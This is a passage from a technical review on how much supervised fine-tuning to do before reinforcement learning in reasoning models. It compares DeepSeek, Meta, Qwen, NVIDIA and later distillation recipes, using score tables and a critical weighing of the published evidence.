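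R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added an initial SFT stage with thousands of examples. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's correct traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. The examples could therefore keep the reflection and checking that R1-Zero had learned through RL. In Wei and Kim's simplified search problem, SFT on this kind of trace avoids the damage that SFT on shortest paths causes.

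DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned through RL without initial SFT, and the DeepSeek researchers call their motive for adding an SFT stage "primarily product-driven". Kang and colleagues cite DeepSeek for the view that initial SFT is necessary for RL, but DeepSeek's results support only a weaker claim.

After the first SFT stage, DeepSeek-R1 went through RL, a second round of SFT that added tasks such as writing, and a final round of RL. These are some of the scores, in percent:

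| Test | R1-Zero, RL only | R1 after first SFT | R1 after first RL | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

Of the results here, the comparison between R1-Zero and R1 after its first RL stage comes closest to a test of SFT. The model with SFT scored 14 points lower on the Chinese olympiad and 5 lower on science questions, but more than 13 higher in programming and 25 higher in following instructions. DeepSeek's researchers say they have shown that SFT may impede exploration. The olympiad and science scores fit that claim, but the programming scores don't. The two runs also differed in more than SFT. DeepSeek rewarded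 only R1 for keeping to one language, and a separate test showed that this reward slightly lowers performance.

R1-Zero succeeded without SFT, but other base models may need it. DeepSeek's researchers note that their base model's pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics, code and reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Training on this data let the model produce plausible solutions for RL to reinforce. When Chu and colleagues ran RL without SFT on a much smaller Llama model, every run failed.

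### Meta and Qwen on keeping SFT small

Meta has made the most direct claim that SFT harms later RL. Its announcement *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes a pipeline of light SFT, then RL, then light direct preference optimization (DPO). Meta reports that "SFT and DPO can over-constrain the model, restricting exploration" during RL and lowering accuracy, especially in reasoning, coding and mathematics.

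Meta responded by having Llama models rate the training data and removing examples they tagged as easy. It cut about half of the SFT data for its smaller models and 95% for Llama 4 Behemoth, which has nearly two trillion parameters. It also chose harder prompts for RL and, during training, dropped those that produced zero advantage.

The announcement contains no scores from a model trained with more SFT or with the easy examples left in. Meta changed the amount of SFT, its difficulty and the RL prompts together, so even a large improvement wouldn't show which change mattered. Dropping prompts with zero advantage is well founded, but the case for keeping only hard SFT examples is much weaker. Hu, Wang and colleagues did the reverse, using easy questions for SFT and hard ones for RL, and got slightly better results than when they divided the questions at random.

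Alibaba's Qwen team gives a similar reason for restraint in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). They wanted the first SFT stage to teach basic reasoning patterns without pushing for high scores right away, so that RL could improve the model more. They recommend using as few examples and training steps as possible in this stage. They also removed questions that an older model could answer without written reasoning, and responses that showed guesswork or heavy repetition. The report doesn't give the size of the final dataset or compare it with a larger one.

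Qwen's largest model scored 70.1% on the 2024 AIME before RL, and 170 steps of RL raised this to 85.1%. The RL set had only 3,995 problems, all new to the model and as hard as possible while still learnable. A model given what Qwen calls "minimal" SFT can therefore already solve most competition problems of this kind. A developer who applied the advice to keep SFT minimal to a weak base model might do far too little of it.

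### NVIDIA's much larger SFT stage

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, by contrast, NVIDIA researchers Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven sets of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples. They trained on each set until scores leveled off, which took five or six epochs on the two largest sets. The researchers suggest that some overfitting helps a model write long solutions.

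Liu, Yang and colleagues then ran the same RL from models trained on two of the sets. On the 2024 AIME, the gap between the two models shrank from 6.6 points before RL to 1.6 after it. They conclude that a stronger SFT model stays ahead. But they estimate that sampling alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The difference between two scores therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.0, so the remaining 1.6-point lead could be chance, though the 5-point narrowing is much less likely to be.

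The stronger model had learned from more examples rather than more passes over the same ones. This agrees with the duration experiments, in which new data usually helped both before and after RL. NVIDIA's practice of training until scores level off is harder to reconcile with those experiments, because the best point to start RL often came before scores leveled off. RL still raised the final model's score by 10.6 points on the 2024 AIME and 16.4 on the 2025 AIME, so five or six epochs didn't prevent improvement. The researchers compared epochs only before RL, so it is unknown whether starting RL from the second or third epoch would have led to a higher final score.

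Kang and colleagues limited answers to about 8,000 tokens. NVIDIA's first RL stage had a similar limit, and about 30% of the model's answers were too long at the start. Scores fell, then recovered to roughly their original level. The large gains came only in later stages, with limits of 16,000 and 24,000 tokens. Kang and colleagues took some of their SFT examples from the same NVIDIA project, so RL might have produced larger gains in their experiments with a higher limit.

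### Adjusting exploration with temperature

Liu, Yang and colleagues also found that a developer can change how much a fine-tuned model explores without repeating SFT. Sampling temperature, T, divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1, they have about 0.975 and 0.025 at T = 0.6. The researchers ran one stage of RL from the same SFT model at three temperatures:

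| Temperature during RL | Entropy during RL | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Starts near 0.15, stays below 0.2 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 |
| 0.85 | Rises from 0.26 to 0.38 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 |
| 1.0 | Falls from 0.4 to 0.22 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 |

They recommend choosing a temperature that keeps entropy, measured after the temperature is applied, at around 0.3. The evidence against a temperature of 0.6 is fairly good, since it came last on every test. The evidence for 0.85 over 1.0 is weaker, because the two differed by only 0.1 points on the 2025 AIME. The 0.3 entropy target comes from only one model family.

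Sampling temperature could also distort experiments on SFT. Longer SFT usually lowers entropy, so if researchers run RL from a short and a long checkpoint at the same temperature, the long one may explore too little only because the temperature is too low for it, which is easy to correct. The NVIDIA results suggest that a poor setting can lower scores by three or four points, as much as many of the differences attributed to SFT. But raising the temperature can also lower accuracy, as it did in Dang and colleagues' experiments.

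### No steady trend toward less SFT

The amounts of SFT that developers report differ enormously:

| Source | SFT before the first RL stage | Evidence for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | None for R1-Zero, thousands of examples for R1 | Scores for both, but other settings differed |
| Meta | About half of the original SFT data, or 5% for Behemoth | Asserted |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | As little as possible, size not given | Asserted |
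| Liu, Yang and colleagues | 2.2 million examples, until scores leveled off | RL from models trained on smaller and larger sets |

Some more recent recipes use very small SFT stages. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes a model that turns written planning problems into mathematical programs. Before GRPO, its developers ran SFT for only 25 updates on 1,410 examples. Of those examples, 405 came from problems that the base model had never solved, where RL would otherwise have no correct rollouts to reinforce.

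A model with a small SFT stage may still have imitated many examples. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) reports that the Chinese company Meituan put varied reasoning data into "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and SFT, partly to increase the model's potential for RL. A small SFT stage followed. If mid-training includes worked solutions, it can teach much the same habits as SFT, so comparing only the SFT stages of two laboratories can be misleading.

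Developers have also changed which examples they use. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report on training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, asserts that a biased initial SFT set can make a model overfit to particular subjects. The developers removed duplicates and near-duplicates to prevent this. The report is one of the few in which a developer discusses overfitting to the example set, as opposed to using too much SFT.

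*SPEAR* (2026), which introduces a distillation method, varies how much of the MATH dataset is used for SFT, from none to most of it, before training Qwen3-4B on the rest with a form of GRPO. The final score was highest when 30% of the data went to SFT, and gradually declined as that share grew. This fits the view that some SFT helps and too much hurts, but using more data for SFT also left less for RL, which could explain the decline.

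### Learning from a teacher's corrections

The clearest change in 2026 is the spread of on-policy distillation. The student model writes its own answers, as in RL, and a teacher model gives its probabilities for the tokens at each position. Training usually reduces a quantity called the reverse KL divergence:

Σ π_student(v) · log[π_student(v) / π_teacher(v)], summed over possible next tokens v

Suppose the student adds with probability 0.6 and multiplies with probability 0.4, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is about 0.75, and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. The student gets this guidance even when every answer in a group is wrong, and it trains on the kinds of mistakes it makes.

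The *Qwen3 Technical Report* contains a direct comparison. The Qwen team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from teachers' answers and continued its training in two ways:

| Further training | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@64 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 90.0 | 42.8 | 83.3 | |
| RL | 67.6 | 90.0 | 55.5 | 83.3 | 17,920 |
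| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 65.5 | 86.7 | 1,800 |

Distillation clearly beat RL on pass@1 with about a tenth of the GPU hours, although those hours cover the student's training but not the teacher's. The Qwen team concludes that distillation expanded the student's exploration while RL did not. The evidence is a 3.3-point gain in pass@64 on each test, which amounts to one problem per test.

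Other developers use several teachers. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used SFT and then GRPO to train a separate expert for each area, such as mathematics or coding, and then distilled all the experts into one model. The year before, it had combined reasoning with other skills through a second round of SFT. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process and reports that the student equaled or beat its strongest teacher in most areas. In *Motif 3* (2026), seven specialists taught a student that had already been through general SFT, with no rewards from a checker at that stage. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling several document-reading specialists into a model with 0.8 billion parameters.

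All four recipes still use SFT. Each specialist at DeepSeek goes through SFT and then RL, so if SFT has made a useful strategy too rare for RL to find, the specialist will lack it and distillation can't transfer it. Distillation mainly replaces the later step of combining skills.

### Which teacher works

A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. *MOPD* (2026) distilled mathematics into a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from two different teachers. One had the same origin as the student and had then been through RL. The other was a separate Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The student scored 51.5% on the 2025 AIME with the related teacher and 45.6% with the larger one. With another version of the loss, it scored 51.8% with the related teacher and 0.9% with the larger one, because training with the larger teacher collapsed after about 18 steps.

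Liu, Li and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) found the same pattern over a wider range of tests. In *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, they compared GRPO and distillation by the number of arithmetic operations each needed. For every token the student writes, GRPO takes about 10 operations per student parameter, and distillation adds 2 per teacher parameter. With a 4-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher, GRPO takes about 40 billion operations per token and distillation about 104 billion.

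At matched settings, GRPO gave more accuracy for the same compute than distillation from an outside teacher, even when the student's SFT examples had come from that teacher. But when the teacher was a GRPO-trained copy of the student, distillation reached the copy's accuracy in mathematics with as little as one-fiftieth of the compute GRPO had needed.

That saving matters only when there are several subjects, because with one subject the developer already has the copy. Training one specialist in mathematics and one in code and then combining them matched GRPO on both subjects together and used 42% less compute across all stages. Liu, Li and colleagues note that developers of recent models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, had adopted this recipe without publishing such a comparison.

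These results are hard to reconcile with Qwen's finding that distillation from larger teachers beat RL with a tenth of the GPU hours. The two teams measured compute differently (GPU hours versus arithmetic operations) and used different starting models and data, but neither paper shows which difference matters. The importance of a closely related teacher is, however, consistent with Yu, He and colleagues' explanation of their SFT results and with the success of PEAR.

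### What developers don't publish

AI laboratories usually report the recipe that produced a released model. They rarely report runs in which heavier SFT produced a worse model, or in which RL made little progress after lighter SFT. DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero's defects is an exception. Meta's warning implies that some of its own runs went badly, but without their scores, readers can't tell how much accuracy was lost or how much SFT caused the loss.

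The evidence also comes mostly from companies that release their models' weights. The developers of the strongest closed models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclose little about how much SFT they use before RL. Liu, Yang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that systematic study of how SFT and RL work together was "notably absent" from technical reports on frontier models. Outsiders can learn more when a developer also releases intermediate checkpoints, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3, because they don't have to rely on the developer's explanation.
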